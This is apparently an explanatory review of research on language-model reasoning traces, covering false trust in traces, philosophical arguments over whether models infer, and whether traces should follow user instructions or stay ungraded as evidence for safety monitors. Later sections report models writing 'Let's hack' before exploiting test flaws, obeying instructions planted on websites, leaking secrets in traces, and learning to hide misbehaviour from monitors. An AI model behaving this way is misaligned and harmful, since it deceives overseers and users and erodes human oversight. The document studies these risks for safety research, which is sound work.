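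This account explains how a trace can be both necessary and misleading, but it doesn't fit the swapped mazes, where the traces contained no notes about the problem. Those results better support the view that extra tokens can help regardless of their content. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) argues that traces help through the facts and values they contain rather than through extra computation. The different results for the mazes and the longer sums suggest that each explanation may be right for some tasks.

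### Whether traces mislead people

The practical case against calling traces "reasoning" rests partly on a user study by Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026). They recruited high-school graduates to judge a model's answers to hard problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person saw eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for judging them correctly. One group of 25 saw only the answers. Other groups of 25 saw the answers with either the raw trace, a summary of it, an argument for the answer, or arguments on both sides.

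| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Raw trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues found that people who saw a trace accepted more of the right answers than people who saw the answer alone, and about the same share of the wrong ones. False trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest when people saw the answer alone, at 47.3%, compared with 41.9% with a trace. The groups were small, so differences of a few points may be chance. Kambhampati and colleagues cite the study as showing that traces make people more likely to accept wrong answers than the answer alone does, but the figures don't support this.

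The evidence better supports a narrower worry, that people may accept wrong answers when they find a trace helpful. When people rated a trace as helpful for understanding how the model reached its answer, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, and about 44% of those accepted answers were wrong. But they rated the trace after judging the answer, so some may have called it helpful because they had already accepted its conclusion. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) similarly found that people's trust tracked whether they agreed with the model's output, even when its reasoning was flawed.

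### From small models to large ones

The maze and arithmetic models each started from random weights and trained on a single task. A large model trains on a great deal of human text before it learns to write long traces, so it has already learned how a phrase like "four groups of three" relates to what follows it. Developers also don't usually pair its training problems with irrelevant traces. Puduppully and colleagues therefore warn against extrapolating directly from their results to the most capable models.

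Trace length can relate to the problem differently in the maze model and in large models. Kambhampati and colleagues object to treating a long trace as a sign of effort. The maze model's traces were longer on loop-free mazes where A* needed a longer search, but this relationship disappeared on cave-like mazes. On 100 empty grids, where the path is trivial, the model solved only five and often wrote until it ran out of space. But *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) reports that the length of large models' traces varies with fine details of a problem. Carrying digits in a sum affects length less in some formats than in others, and this pattern becomes more like the one in people as models get larger. The study doesn't settle whether the traces are faithful, but its results are hard to explain if length has little to do with the problem.

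The results from small models show that a trace can help a model without being a sound argument. They don't show how often a large model's traces are sound, or whether its answers depend on them. Experiments that alter large models' traces test this dependence more directly. The advice to stop looking for meaning in traces therefore goes further than the evidence, which supports looking for meaning without assuming it is there.

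Checking the answer is good advice when someone can do it, as with a path through a maze. It helps less with medical or legal questions whose answers no program can check, and checking an answer can't show why the model gave it.

Kambhampati and colleagues narrow the disagreement by exempting two things from their view. The first is tool calls, the instructions a model sends to other software while it works, because the software has to be able to process them and they may have irreversible effects. Tool calls and reasoning aren't always separate, though, since Ronacher saw models write their reasoning into a command-line tool. The second is research into how intermediate tokens help the model itself. If that research found that a model used the steps in its trace as a reader would understand them, it would supply the evidence of meaning that Kambhampati and colleagues say is missing.

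## The view that models do not infer, so standards of inference do not apply

Kambhampati and colleagues doubt that a trace has a reliable meaning for its readers. Some philosophers have a more basic doubt about whether a language model makes inferences at all. If it doesn't, calling trace B a bad inference is a mistake, because only something that makes inferences can make bad ones.

*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways of not being rational. A person who believes both that Paris is in France and that it isn't is irrational, because standards of rationality apply to people and this person fails to meet them. A toaster is arational, because the standards don't apply to it. This dispute concerns a sense of "rational" in which behaviour has to arise in the right way from states that represent the world, such as beliefs. That is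 more demanding than the sense engineers sometimes use, in which any system that does its job well is rational.

Even if models are arational, a reader can still judge a trace as a piece of writing. Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, distinguishes an argument, which is a set of statements with some marked as premises and one as the conclusion, from an inference, which is a movement of thought. Trace B is a poor argument no matter who or what wrote it. Someone who thinks models are arational can accept this and deny only that the model reasoned badly in writing it.

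### The argument that models do not think

Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn't think*, go further and argue that language models have no thoughts. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, set out their argument as two premises:

- R1. If language models think, they are rational.
- R2. If language models think, they are not rational.

If thinking would make a model both rational and not rational, the model can't think. Gottlieb and colleagues call a thinker rational if most of its inferences are correct, and they call an inference correct if the beliefs it starts from entail or support the belief it ends with.

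The case for R2 is that a model's starting beliefs could only be about text. It might have learned that "£8" often follows a certain kind of question about pens, but this fact about words doesn't support any conclusion about what pens cost. A model that drew such a conclusion would be confusing words with the things they stand for. If its conclusions were also about words, its inferences could be correct, but it would be thinking only about text. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) draws a similar contrast between people, who see smoke and infer that there is a real fire, and a model, which predicts the word "fire" because it often comes with the word "smoke".

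R2 depends partly on what models represent, which researchers can investigate. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes an experiment with a network trained to play the board game Othello. Researchers could read the position of the pieces from the network's activations. When they altered the activations so that a black piece became white, the network's moves changed to suit the altered board. This suggests that the network represented the board and not only which moves tend to follow which, though it doesn't prove that the network had beliefs.

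Stoljar and Zhang don't present R1 as a necessary truth, and they allow for the mistakes that psychologists find in ordinary human reasoning. But if none of a supposed thinker's beliefs ever supported any other, they think it would be better to conclude that it isn't a thinker than that it is an extremely irrational one.

Gottlieb and colleagues object that an incorrect inference is still an inference. A maths teacher who finds one in a pupil's homework doesn't conclude that the pupil made no inference. They argue that anything irrational makes incorrect inferences, and that making inferences is a way of thinking, so anything irrational thinks.

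This reply doesn't refute R1 by itself, because Stoljar and Zhang could accept every step and answer that a model isn't irrational either, since it makes no inferences. To refute R1, Gottlieb and colleagues also need to show that a thinker's inferences could nearly all be bad. Theories of what inference is give this claim some support.

### Three accounts of inference

Boghossian holds that a thinker who makes an inference takes the premises to support the conclusion, and draws the conclusion because of that. Someone who thinks "it rained last night, so the streets are wet" bases the second belief on the first. Other people can ask whether the first belief is a good reason for the second, and hold the thinker responsible for reasoning well or badly. Boghossian contrasts this with a depressive in whom the thought "I am having so much fun" always leads to thoughts about how much suffering there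 is in the world. This is mere association, because the first thought causes the second but isn't a reason for it.

The thinker need not be aware of taking the premises to support the conclusion. Boghossian compares this to using a phone, where people first follow the instructions deliberately and later do so without noticing. One sign that someone has made an inference is that "so" or "therefore" would fit before the conclusion. That sign isn't much use with language models, because they are trained on many human arguments. The word "so" appears in trace B but not in trace A, which is the better argument.

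Boghossian explicitly excludes machines because we don't hold them responsible for their reasoning, though we might hold their designers or users responsible. He also ties responsibility to control, which matters for judging a model that only partly controls its trace. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that even for people, Boghossian's account can't plausibly explain all the knowledge we ordinarily think we gain by inference.

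In *Inferential Transitions*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2018) want an account that also covers quick and unconscious inferences. They cite an experiment in which people saw a sentence like "if p then q" for two and a half seconds, then p for a twentieth of a second, too briefly to be aware of it. This made them readier to process q. Flashing q instead did not make them readier to process p. An association between p and q would normally work in both directions, so the result suggests that people's minds were following a logical rule.

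On their account, a step from one thought to another is an inference if it meets three conditions. Both thoughts must have a structure like that of a sentence, made of parts that combine in a definite way. A rule built into the system must lead from the structure of the first thought to the structure of the second. And nothing else may intervene to cause the step. One such rule is:

F(x); if F(x), then G(x); therefore G(x)

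The rule applies whether x is a street or a chair, because it depends only on the form of the thoughts. Calling the rule built in means that the system, other things being equal, produces the conclusion whenever it has thoughts that fit the premises. The system doesn't need to consult a statement of the rule. If it did, it would need another rule for applying that statement, and so on without end, as Lewis Carroll pointed out in 1895.

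Cameron Buckner's account of inference, as Gottlieb and colleagues present it, is less demanding: an inference can be a judgment that the present case is similar to earlier ones. Some lions in the Selous Game Reserve have learned that giraffes, which they would normally leave alone, are safe to attack when stuck in a sandy riverbed. A lioness who sees a giraffe stuck there judges that this is one of the safe cases, and attacks. Buckner wanted his account to include animals and infants, which have no language, and he treats inference as a refined kind of association.

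All three accounts allow for bad inferences. On Boghossian's account, a thinker can take a premise to support a conclusion that it doesn't support. On Buckner's, the lioness can misjudge the depth of the sand. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account is the most useful against R1 because the built-in rule could itself be bad. For example, a mind might always move from "if it rained, the streets are wet" and "the streets are wet" to "it rained". A mind that had only such rules would reason badly nearly all the time but would still make inferences. R1 therefore looks doubtful as a claim about thinkers in general, though Stoljar and Zhang could still say that we should be slow to interpret anything as such a mind.

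The accounts differ on whether language models infer. Boghossian's excludes them. They might easily qualify under Buckner's, since neural networks are good at recognising that a new case resembles old ones. For Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, the answer depends on what happens inside the model, and the evidence on that is mixed. Gottlieb and colleagues cite research suggesting that transformers don't use variable binding, which is keeping track of which item fills which place in a rule. But Chalmers describes work by Feng and colleagues in which a program read facts such as "Greg lives in Italy" from a model's activations, partly by detecting which name the model had linked to which country. Even if models have sentence-like representations, they might still move between them by association rather than inference.

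### A test for association

*Language and Thought* (2025) argues that once we see that models do more than repeat their training data, the conclusion that they make inferences "needs little argument". It notes that we use models to summarise, converse and write essays, and that Descartes and Turing took the ability to converse as a mark of reason. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) bases the opposite conclusion on how models compute. It describes a model as a kind of Markov kernel, a rule that turns the present state into probabilities for the next one, and says that standard definitions of reasoning don't fit such a process.

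Gottlieb and colleagues judge whether a system infers by looking at what can change its transitions from one thought to another. They argue that its abilities don't settle the question, because our visual system has to make inferences about distance and shape before we can see, and nobody thinks that we ourselves make those inferences. Its mechanism doesn't settle the question either, because a system that predicts tokens may be doing something else by predicting them.

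Their test, which comes from Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, is whether the step from one thought to another responds to evidence. If you learn that bananas are really red and that someone has tricked you into thinking they are yellow, you will stop inferring that something is yellow because it is a banana. An association doesn't respond to evidence like this. Someone who once vomited after eating lutefisk, a Scandinavian fish dish, may still feel sick at the smell after learning that poison, not the fish, made them vomit.

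Two things can change an association. In extinction, one half of a pair keeps appearing without the other. A dog that has learned to salivate at a bell will eventually stop if the bell keeps ringing and no food comes. In counterconditioning, one half acquires a new positive or negative value, as when a shock collar teaches a dog not to leave the yard. Gottlieb and colleagues build their argument on this contrast:

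- A1. If extinction or counterconditioning can directly change a transition between thoughts, and nothing else can, including reasons, then the transition is probably associative.
- A2. This is true of the transitions in language models.

They conclude that these transitions are probably associative, though they don't claim to know that models have thoughts. If models do think, then on this view their minds are purely associative, and nothing they do counts as inferring well or badly. Changes must also be direct, because removing part of a person's brain would break both inferences and associations, so it wouldn't show which had been there.

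### Four ways to change what a model does

Gottlieb and colleagues defend A2 by going through four ways of changing a model's behaviour after pretraining, the initial stage in which the model learns to predict text.

One way is to continue the pretraining. They imagine a model that has only ever trained on the sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and therefore always writes "furiously" after "sleep". If it then trains on Wikipedia, where the two words rarely occur together, it will gradually start writing something like "peacefully" instead. They call this extinction, because "sleep" keeps appearing without "furiously".

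Another is fine-tuning, particularly reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. Suppose a model has picked up the reply "that's a stupid question" from internet forums. Raters give it low scores, and the model stops using it. Gottlieb and colleagues call this counterconditioning because the low score discourages the behaviour, as the shock collar does. They don't assume that the model feels anything. The training that produces reasoning models would presumably count as counterconditioning too.

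Developers and users can also adjust sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how often the software picks a less likely token. Gottlieb and colleagues compare this to electrodes that make you think of food whenever you try to solve an equation. The electrodes would disrupt your thinking without showing how you had been thinking. Gottlieb and colleagues therefore don't count adjusting these settings as a direct way of changing a transition.

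The last way is to chat with the model, which they admit is the hardest case. A user can give a model what look like reasons, and it will respond to them. If the user writes that 1 goes with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7, the model can work out that 4 goes with 9. They accept that this looks like learning and not much like conditioning.

Gottlieb and colleagues deny that it is a response to reasons. A normative reason counts in favour of doing something, while a motivating reason is the one a person acts on. Health is a normative reason to eat vegetables, but a child's motivating reason may be only to please a parent. If a user tells a model that Baltimore isn't in Texas, the message gives it a normative reason to stop calling Baltimore the capital of Texas. For the message to be the model's motivating reason, they argue, the model would have to believe it. They hold that any beliefs a model has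 lie in its weights, the numbers set by training, which don't change during a chat. So, on their view, the message can't become a belief and therefore can't be the model's motivating reason.

They also consider whether a message might work by directing the model's attention, since we sometimes criticise people for what they attend to. For example, an employer who notices only the weak points in some applicants' CVs because of a prejudice is attending irrationally. But on the account of attention they discuss, this is irrational only because an inference controls what the employer attends to. We would therefore need to know whether models infer before we could apply that account to them.

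Chatting is a bigger problem for the argument than they allow. A1 applies only when extinction and counterconditioning are the only direct ways to change a transition, and they agree that chatting is neither. If chatting directly changes a model's transitions, A2 is false even if the change isn't a response to reasons. Their argument therefore works only if chatting doesn't really change transitions at all, and their only reason for saying so is that the weights stay the same.

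Gottlieb and colleagues' treatment of training is also open to question. Nearly every lasting change to a network comes from training, and they classify both kinds of training as conditioning. Imagine a network that followed the rule about F and G perfectly, for any F and G. Its transitions would still count as associative under the test, because only more training could make it stop. They say that their claim is about mental processes, not the network that runs them, but here the test seems to measure the network. Schools use marks and praise to teach children to reason, and we don't conclude that the children only associate.

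### Whether beliefs must lie in the weights

Gottlieb and colleagues cite Chalmers for the claim that standing beliefs lie in the weights. But Chalmers also describes active judgments. A person believes that Paris is the capital of France even while asleep, and in a network the counterpart of that standing belief would be in the weights. A person may also be actively judging that France has won more medals than Australia, and the counterpart of that judgment would be in the activations, which change with every message.

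This matters because Gottlieb and colleagues themselves count active judgments as thoughts. They say that a thinker's relation to a motivating reason must be at least as strong as belief, but they don't explain why a present judgment would be too weak. A driver who turns round after hearing on the radio that a bridge is closed is acting for a reason, even if the driver has forgotten it the next day.

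They could reply that a model forgets a message completely when the conversation ends. But until then, the message stays in the text, and the model takes it in again with every token it writes. The forgetful person at Levy and colleagues' whiteboard could still respond to reasons written on the board. It would be odd to say that this person had no reasons, whether we count the board as part of the thinker or as something the thinker keeps reading.

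The argument from frozen weights also depends on what "the model" means. Gottlieb and colleagues mostly mean the underlying model, not the many copies of it that run in separate conversations, and they hope that nothing depends on this distinction. The weights are the same in every conversation, so if the thinker is the underlying model, a conversation doesn't change it. But a running copy has its own text and activations, which do change, so the argument is much weaker for a copy.

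None of this proves that models respond to reasons. A model given a message about the banana prank may answer "red" because it followed the evidence, or because the word "red" in the message made that answer more likely. One could test this with a message that mentions red bananas but gives no reason to change the answer, such as a passage from a fairy tale. If models changed their answers only when given evidence, simple word association would be a poor explanation.

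Gottlieb and colleagues set aside some relevant evidence from experiments that edit a model directly. Chalmers describes one in which researchers altered a layer of GPT-J, an older language model, so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then generated advice to fly to Rome to see the tower, which is a sensible conclusion from the false belief. But given the prompt "Rome has a tower called", it did not go on to name the Eiffel Tower. The new belief had some, but not all, of the consequences it should have had, so the experiment doesn't clearly favour inference or association.

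There may also be no sharp line between association and inference. *Inference in (neuro)cognitive systems* proposes a continuum from merely causal transitions to conscious inferences expressed in language, and Buckner holds a similar view. Gottlieb and colleagues agree that the line may not be perfectly sharp. But if inference is a refined kind of association, showing that a model associates doesn't show that it fails to infer. Gottlieb and colleagues use Buckner's account to argue that bad inferences are inferences, but if that account is correct, their conclusion about models doesn't follow.

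### Reasons that a model writes for itself

The list of four interventions leaves out the model's own trace. Like a user's message, a trace enters the text and affects what comes next without changing the weights. The argument from frozen weights would therefore imply that nothing in a trace can be a motivating reason either, and if that argument fails for messages, it also fails for traces.

The difference between normative and motivating reasons is close to the difference between validity and faithfulness. A valid trace gives a good reason for the answer, but that reason is the model's own only if the trace is also faithful. Chalmers compares a trace to a person thinking out loud, where the spoken steps feed back into the reasoning, but warns that traces are often unfaithful and usually leave out a great deal. A trace may therefore give a reason like the child's health, which is a good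 reason to eat vegetables but was not why the child ate them.

Showing that the answer depends on the trace wouldn't be enough to show that the model infers. The depressive's thought about suffering depends on the thought about fun, but isn't inferred from it. When a step in the trace changes, the answer would also have to change to the one that the new step supports. Suppose a researcher edits trace A so that it says twelve pens make five groups. A model that used this step as a reason should answer £10. If it answered £7, the edit would have changed the answer, but the model wouldn't have used the step as a reason.

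For Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, the change should also follow the same pattern whatever the problem is about. A researcher could replace the pens with an invented object and use unusual prices, so that the model would be less likely to rely on familiar phrases. The arithmetic models that Puduppully and colleagues trained sometimes did badly on a related test because they kept working towards a quantity that the question no longer asked for. This looks more like habit than inference, but it happened only sometimes, and Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum hold that a mind can have a rule built in even if it seldom manages to follow it. Outputs can therefore be evidence for or against their kind of inference, but researchers would need to understand the model's internal workings to be confident either way.

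It is also unclear whether the thinker that infers is the model alone or the model together with its text. The sentences in a trace clearly have the structure that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum require, but their account is about thoughts, and a written sentence is a thought only if the text is part of the thinker. Anyone who accepts that a whiteboard can be part of the thinker who uses it has a reason to accept the same about a model's text.

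### Whether standards of coherence apply

Hofweber and colleagues ask the narrower question of whether a model's beliefs ought to be consistent with one another. Their answer depends on how the model was trained.

The argument begins with whether models have beliefs. Tracks in the snow carry information about local wildlife, but the snow doesn't know anything. Even a state that represents the world need not be a belief. A false belief is defective, but truth isn't the standard for everything that goes on in a mind. For example, there is nothing wrong with imagining that you are the head chef of a French restaurant just because you aren't, though believing it would be a mistake.

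A model that has only been pretrained has a different standard, matching its training text. It may build an accurate picture of the world because this helps it predict text. But an inaccurate picture that predicted the text better would meet this standard better, so Hofweber and colleagues conclude that such a model generally has no beliefs. Its training text also contradicts itself, so there is no reason to demand consistency from the model. They regard these models as generally arational.

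Fine-tuning can change this when raters reward true answers, because training then selects the model's internal states partly for their contribution to truth, and those states can become beliefs. Two contradictory beliefs can't both be true, so a model with beliefs ought to avoid contradictions. Hofweber and colleagues think a model can also acquire beliefs if developers choose its training text for its truth, or connect the model to the world through something like a camera. They acknowledge that raters reward what they think is true, which isn't always true.

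They make a similar case for degrees of belief. To measure how strongly a model believes a statement p, they ask it "Is it the case that p?" and add up the probabilities of all the ways it might say yes and all the ways it might say no:

degree of belief in p = P(yes) ÷ (P(yes) + P(no))

Suppose we ask whether twelve pens cost £8, and the model gives a probability of 0.6 to some form of yes, 0.2 to some form of no and 0.2 to evasive replies. Leaving out the evasive replies, its degree of belief is 0.6 ÷ 0.8, or 0.75. The measure assumes that the model isn't lying, since it only captures what the model says.

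Now suppose that the same method gives 0.4 for the statement that twelve pens don't cost £8. The two figures should add up to 1, and they add up to 1.15. Hofweber and colleagues explain what is wrong with this by using a result that the philosopher James Joyce published in 1998. We can score the inaccuracy of a set of beliefs by taking the gap between each degree of belief and the truth, counting truth as 1 and falsehood as 0, and adding up the squares of the gaps. A lower score is better:

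| Degrees of belief | Score if the pens cost £8 | Score if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 and 0.4 | 0.2225 | 0.9225 |
| 0.675 and 0.325 | 0.2113 | 0.9113 |

The second pair adds up to 1 and is more accurate whatever the pens cost. Joyce proved that degrees of belief that break the laws of probability can always be improved in this way. Anything that aims at the truth therefore has a reason to obey those laws, and Hofweber and colleagues conclude that this applies to models fine-tuned for truthfulness as well as to people.

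It is hard to test whether a particular model meets the standard. A fine-tuned model that contradicts itself may be failing to be coherent, or it may be accurately reproducing contradictions in its training text. Researchers could tell which only by controlling how consistent that text was, which isn't possible with the huge collections developers use. In a companion study, the same group trained a model from scratch on partly artificial text. The model's probabilities tracked the amount of incoherence in the text, and the group largely takes this as a sign that standards of rationality do have an effect.

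This seems to conflict with Gottlieb and colleagues, who see the same fine-tuning as mere conditioning. The two positions are compatible, though, because Gottlieb and colleagues' is about how a thinker moves between beliefs, while the other is about the beliefs themselves. A mind could have beliefs that ought to be consistent and still get from one to the next only by association. Hofweber and colleagues agree that fine-tuning changes a model's beliefs from outside, and that this isn't a rational process for the model itself.

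They also think that standards for revising beliefs over time don't yet apply to language models, because it is unclear what would count as evidence for a model that can't perceive anything. They say that people get evidence by observing the world or by learning from what others tell them, but they don't pursue the question of why a user's message couldn't be evidence for a model.

This limit matters for traces because a trace unfolds over time. If a model will agree, after finishing its trace, both that twelve pens cost £8 and that they cost £6, Hofweber and colleagues can say that it has beliefs it ought not to have together. Their argument doesn't show that the model did anything wrong when it moved from "12 minus 4 is 8" to "£8". Truth is also less clearly the standard for the steps of a trace than for the answer, since training often rewards only the answer.

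## Whether a trace should obey instructions or be left alone as evidence

Developers have to decide how to train models to write traces. Kwon and colleagues want a model to follow its user's instructions in the trace as well as in the answer. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, want people to read traces for signs of misbehaviour. They worry that training models to write traces in an approved way would make the traces worse evidence.

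### The case for user control

Customers pay for every token of a trace, so some will want to cap its length. Someone who reads Hindi more easily than English may want the trace in Hindi, to see how the model reached its conclusion. An engineer may want it in JSON so that other software can read it. Kwon and colleagues argue that structured traces are also easier to audit, because a program can check whether each step is consistent with the others or cites its evidence.

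They also predict that a model which follows its user's rules while reasoning should be less likely to take illegitimate shortcuts and harder for malicious text to derail. Their experiments measured whether models obey, but did not test whether obedient models cheat less.

Privacy gives users a more pressing reason to want control. *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning* (Puerto, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a model holds a secret announcement about a library's restoration and may reveal it only to someone who gives the right keyword. The model must never write the keyword, and it must keep the announcement out of its trace. When a user asked for the news without giving the keyword, one model politely refused, but its trace contained both the keyword and the announcement, each followed by a reminder not to mention it.

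Hiding the trace doesn't solve this problem. In earlier work cited by Puerto and colleagues, Green and colleagues found that models broke privacy instructions in their traces between 19% and 78% of the time. They also showed that an attacker's instructions can make a model copy its hidden trace into its visible answer. An assistant with access to someone's email could come across such instructions on a website.

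Puerto and colleagues reason that a model that follows instructions in its trace should also keep secrets there, because a privacy rule is an instruction. This approach would work for any rule a user chose, without separate training for each kind of secret. They fine-tuned models on traces that followed harmless instructions, such as "reason in the voice of Master Yoda", and the models then leaked less in 11 of 12 comparisons.

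### The case for leaving traces alone

Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, base their argument on the fact that developers usually grade a model's answers but not its traces. A model that admits in its answer to cheating on a task will probably get a low score, so training teaches it not to admit this. Training puts no such direct pressure on an ungraded trace, which may still contain what the model has learned to leave out of its answer.

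Models have often stated their plans or reasons openly in their traces. Some have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test, or explained that they were transferring money because of instructions on a website. A monitor, a program that reads traces as the model works, can flag such passages so that a person can review the action or software can block it.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* makes a similar case, describing an ungraded trace as "a private space" where a model, like a person, can think without punishment. It adds that training favours traces that help the model reach a good answer, so the trace should contain useful working as well as candid remarks.

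Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a trace might reveal misbehaviour. A model has to write down some of its working on long enough problems, and models tend to think aloud even when they don't need to. The second reason is less dependable, because further training could remove the tendency. Even on hard problems, a model may write down only harmless parts of its working, while the parts that would reveal misbehaviour stay in its activations.

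They therefore warn against grading traces for brevity, a certain style, inoffensive content or valid steps. These include much of what users might want to control. Developers can also change traces without grading them. The same weights produce the trace and the answer, so training that makes answers more pleasing may also make traces more pleasing. If the people who rate answers can see the traces, the traces may influence their ratings. Training has probably shaped every released model's traces to some degree, so in practice leaving traces alone means avoiding direct pressure and watching for indirect pressure.

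Korbak and colleagues don't treat this as an absolute rule. They think a developer might reasonably supervise a model's steps if doing so made the model much safer and its traces only slightly less informative. They also take no side on whether companies should show traces to users. Users could report problems they found, but companies might then train models to produce traces that look safe, to avoid legal trouble or embarrassment.

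### Bad reasoning can be good evidence

The pens example shows why someone might warn against rewarding valid steps. Suppose a model prices pens by subtracting 4 from the number the customer wants. Trace B, "12 minus 4 is 8, so £8", reveals this. A reader could then predict that the model will charge £11 for 15 pens, when the right price is £10.

Suppose developers reward valid traces. The model might improve by learning to divide the pens into groups of three, or it might learn to write trace A while still subtracting 4 to get its answer. In the second case, the trace would be a better argument but worse evidence, because the reader would no longer have any warning about the 15 pens.

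People can therefore use traces as evidence without deciding whether a model reasons well, or at all, just as a doctor can learn from a rash, which involves no reasoning. But the trace must be related to the model's behaviour in a way that a reader can recognise, so the doubts that Kambhampati and colleagues raise about meaning still matter.

Researchers call a trace monitorable to the extent that someone can use it to detect or predict what the model does. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes scoring two aspects of monitorability, legibility (whether a person can follow the trace) and coverage (whether the trace contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer). A flawed argument can score well on both if it is clear and complete.

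### What developers do in practice

DeepSeek has graded some traces on purpose, while OpenAI and Anthropic have done so by accident. Redwood Research says the accident with Claude Mythos Preview was at least Anthropic's second independent incident, and mainly criticises the company's processes. It argues that mistakes like this would be dangerous with more powerful systems, especially once AI does more of the development work and people check less of it.

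*Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, has a section titled "Exposing the Chain of Thought Reasoning To Grading Pressure Quite a Lot". According to the commentary, Anthropic argues that its models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, partly because they do badly on tests of keeping things out of their traces. Anthropic accepts that many of its other safety claims would fail if this claim were wrong. If developers taught models to control their traces for users' benefit, they would weaken the evidence from those tests.

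Industry recommendations so far focus on measurement. The *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, which represents large AI developers, warns that technical and commercial pressures could make traces uninformative. It recommends that developers treat monitorability as a key metric when they build and release models. In a talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak says most policies in this area involve complex trade-offs, but he sees no significant downside to measuring monitorability and using the results in such decisions. He notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have begun to discuss monitorability in the documents they publish with new models.

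### Whether obedience spreads

A trace in French can reveal as much as one in English, and Puerto and colleagues don't propose training models to evade monitors. The two sides disagree about what else a model learns when it learns to follow instructions in its trace. Training on instructions about format or privacy might affect only how the model follows those instructions, or it might give the model a general ability to control what its trace reveals, which it could then use without being asked.

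Puerto and colleagues reply that the evidence of harm comes from a different kind of training. In the work that alarmed Korbak and colleagues, researchers used reinforcement learning to penalise a model whenever a monitor detected misbehaviour in its trace, and the model learned to hide it. Puerto and colleagues instead fine-tuned models on examples of obeying explicit requests, without using a monitor or trying to suppress any behaviour. They add that the only unwanted behaviour in their setting is leaking private data. A program can find a leak by searching the trace for the secret, so the model can't conceal one.

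The difference in training method is a good reason not to assume the same harm. The point about searching for secrets is weaker, because it covers only leaks that the researchers already know how to find, while the worry is about other misconduct, for which nobody has a list of search terms. Puerto and colleagues add that traces are often unfaithful, which limits their use for monitoring, and they leave the wider question to others. But Korbak and colleagues already accept that traces are imperfect evidence, and such evidence can still be worth protecting.

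The success of the privacy study also gives some reason for concern. Its training examples included nothing about secrets, yet models trained to reason like Master Yoda or in bullet points became better at leaving passwords out of their traces. Practice at following instructions about style made them better at following instructions about content, even when they had to use information without writing it down, as they do when checking whether a user's password is right. The researchers intended the models to leave this information out, which makes the trace less complete.

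In a research note for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, Nishimura-Gasparian (2026) tested more directly how far obedience generalises to other instructions. He trained four open-weight models, each on only 240 examples of traces that followed the kinds of instruction Kwon and colleagues had used. On a separate set of instructions about traces, average compliance rose from 2.9% to 8.8%. Some of the largest gains were on instructions to avoid certain words or to add given sentences. One instruction in this set closely resembled one from training, but excluding it only reduced the gain from 5.9 to 5.0 percentage points.

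Compliance of 8.8% is still low. But Nishimura-Gasparian suggests that the models already had some of this ability and a little training brought it out, in which case developers could do the same by accident. According to the note, leading developers are unlikely to train for this kind of control on purpose, but Puerto and colleagues encourage them to include similar training in their much larger programmes. Puerto and colleagues also plan to work on reinforcement learning that rewards obedience. That work would weaken their reply to Korbak and colleagues, which relies partly on their having used only supervised examples.

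Neither study shows that obedience makes traces less useful as evidence. Both tested models that had been given instructions about their traces, and a model that leaves out a word on request may never leave anything out unprompted. Nishimura-Gasparian did not measure monitorability but planned to later. To test this directly, researchers could train a model to follow instructions about format and privacy, then give it tasks with no instructions about the trace and see whether monitors caught less of its misbehaviour than before the training.

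Developers could avoid some of the conflict by letting users direct only the visible answer. A user who wanted the working in Hindi or JSON could ask for it there without changing the trace. This wouldn't help users who want to save money or keep secrets out of the trace. Monitors also couldn't rely on the visible working in place of the trace. *The Monitorability Gap Between Reasoning in Thinking and Reasoning in the Output* compares the two kinds of text in six models and finds systematic differences, for example in how much the model checks its work and backtracks.

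### Training traces to reveal more

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) argue in *Monitorability Is Trainable* that the right training can make a trace more informative, although both sides tend to assume that shaping a trace makes it less so. They point out that ordinary training shapes a trace to help the model score well, while a monitor uses it for a different purpose. An ungraded trace has no particular reason to contain everything a monitor needs.

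Their method rewards a trace for carrying information about the output that follows it. For a question x, the model writes n traces z₁, …, zₙ, each with an output y. The reward for trace i is

rᵢ = (1 ÷ length of yᵢ) × [log P(yᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log(average of P(yᵢ | x, zₖ) over all n traces)]

Suppose a one-token answer has a probability of 0.9 after its own trace and 0.3 after the only other trace. The average is 0.6, so the reward for its own trace is log(0.9 ÷ 0.6), or about 0.41. If the answer were equally likely after either trace, the reward would be zero. A model that always answers £8 to the pens question would therefore get zero reward for both trace A and trace B. The reward depends only on whether the trace helps to predict the output, not on whether the reasoning is good.

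A model could cheat by inventing a private code in which, say, "hmm" meant £8. The method discourages this by penalising changes to the outputs that follow a given trace. It also concentrates on the less informative traces, so the model can't do well just by improving traces that were already clear.

Anwar and colleagues trained the larger gpt-oss model to write shorter traces. Its average monitorability score on a set of hard science questions, as judged by another language model, fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. Their method recovered 56% of this loss while keeping 80% of the saving in tokens, but it recovered only 24% of the loss on AIME problems. Training a model to write shorter traces can therefore make them less informative even if the model doesn't learn to conceal its reasoning.

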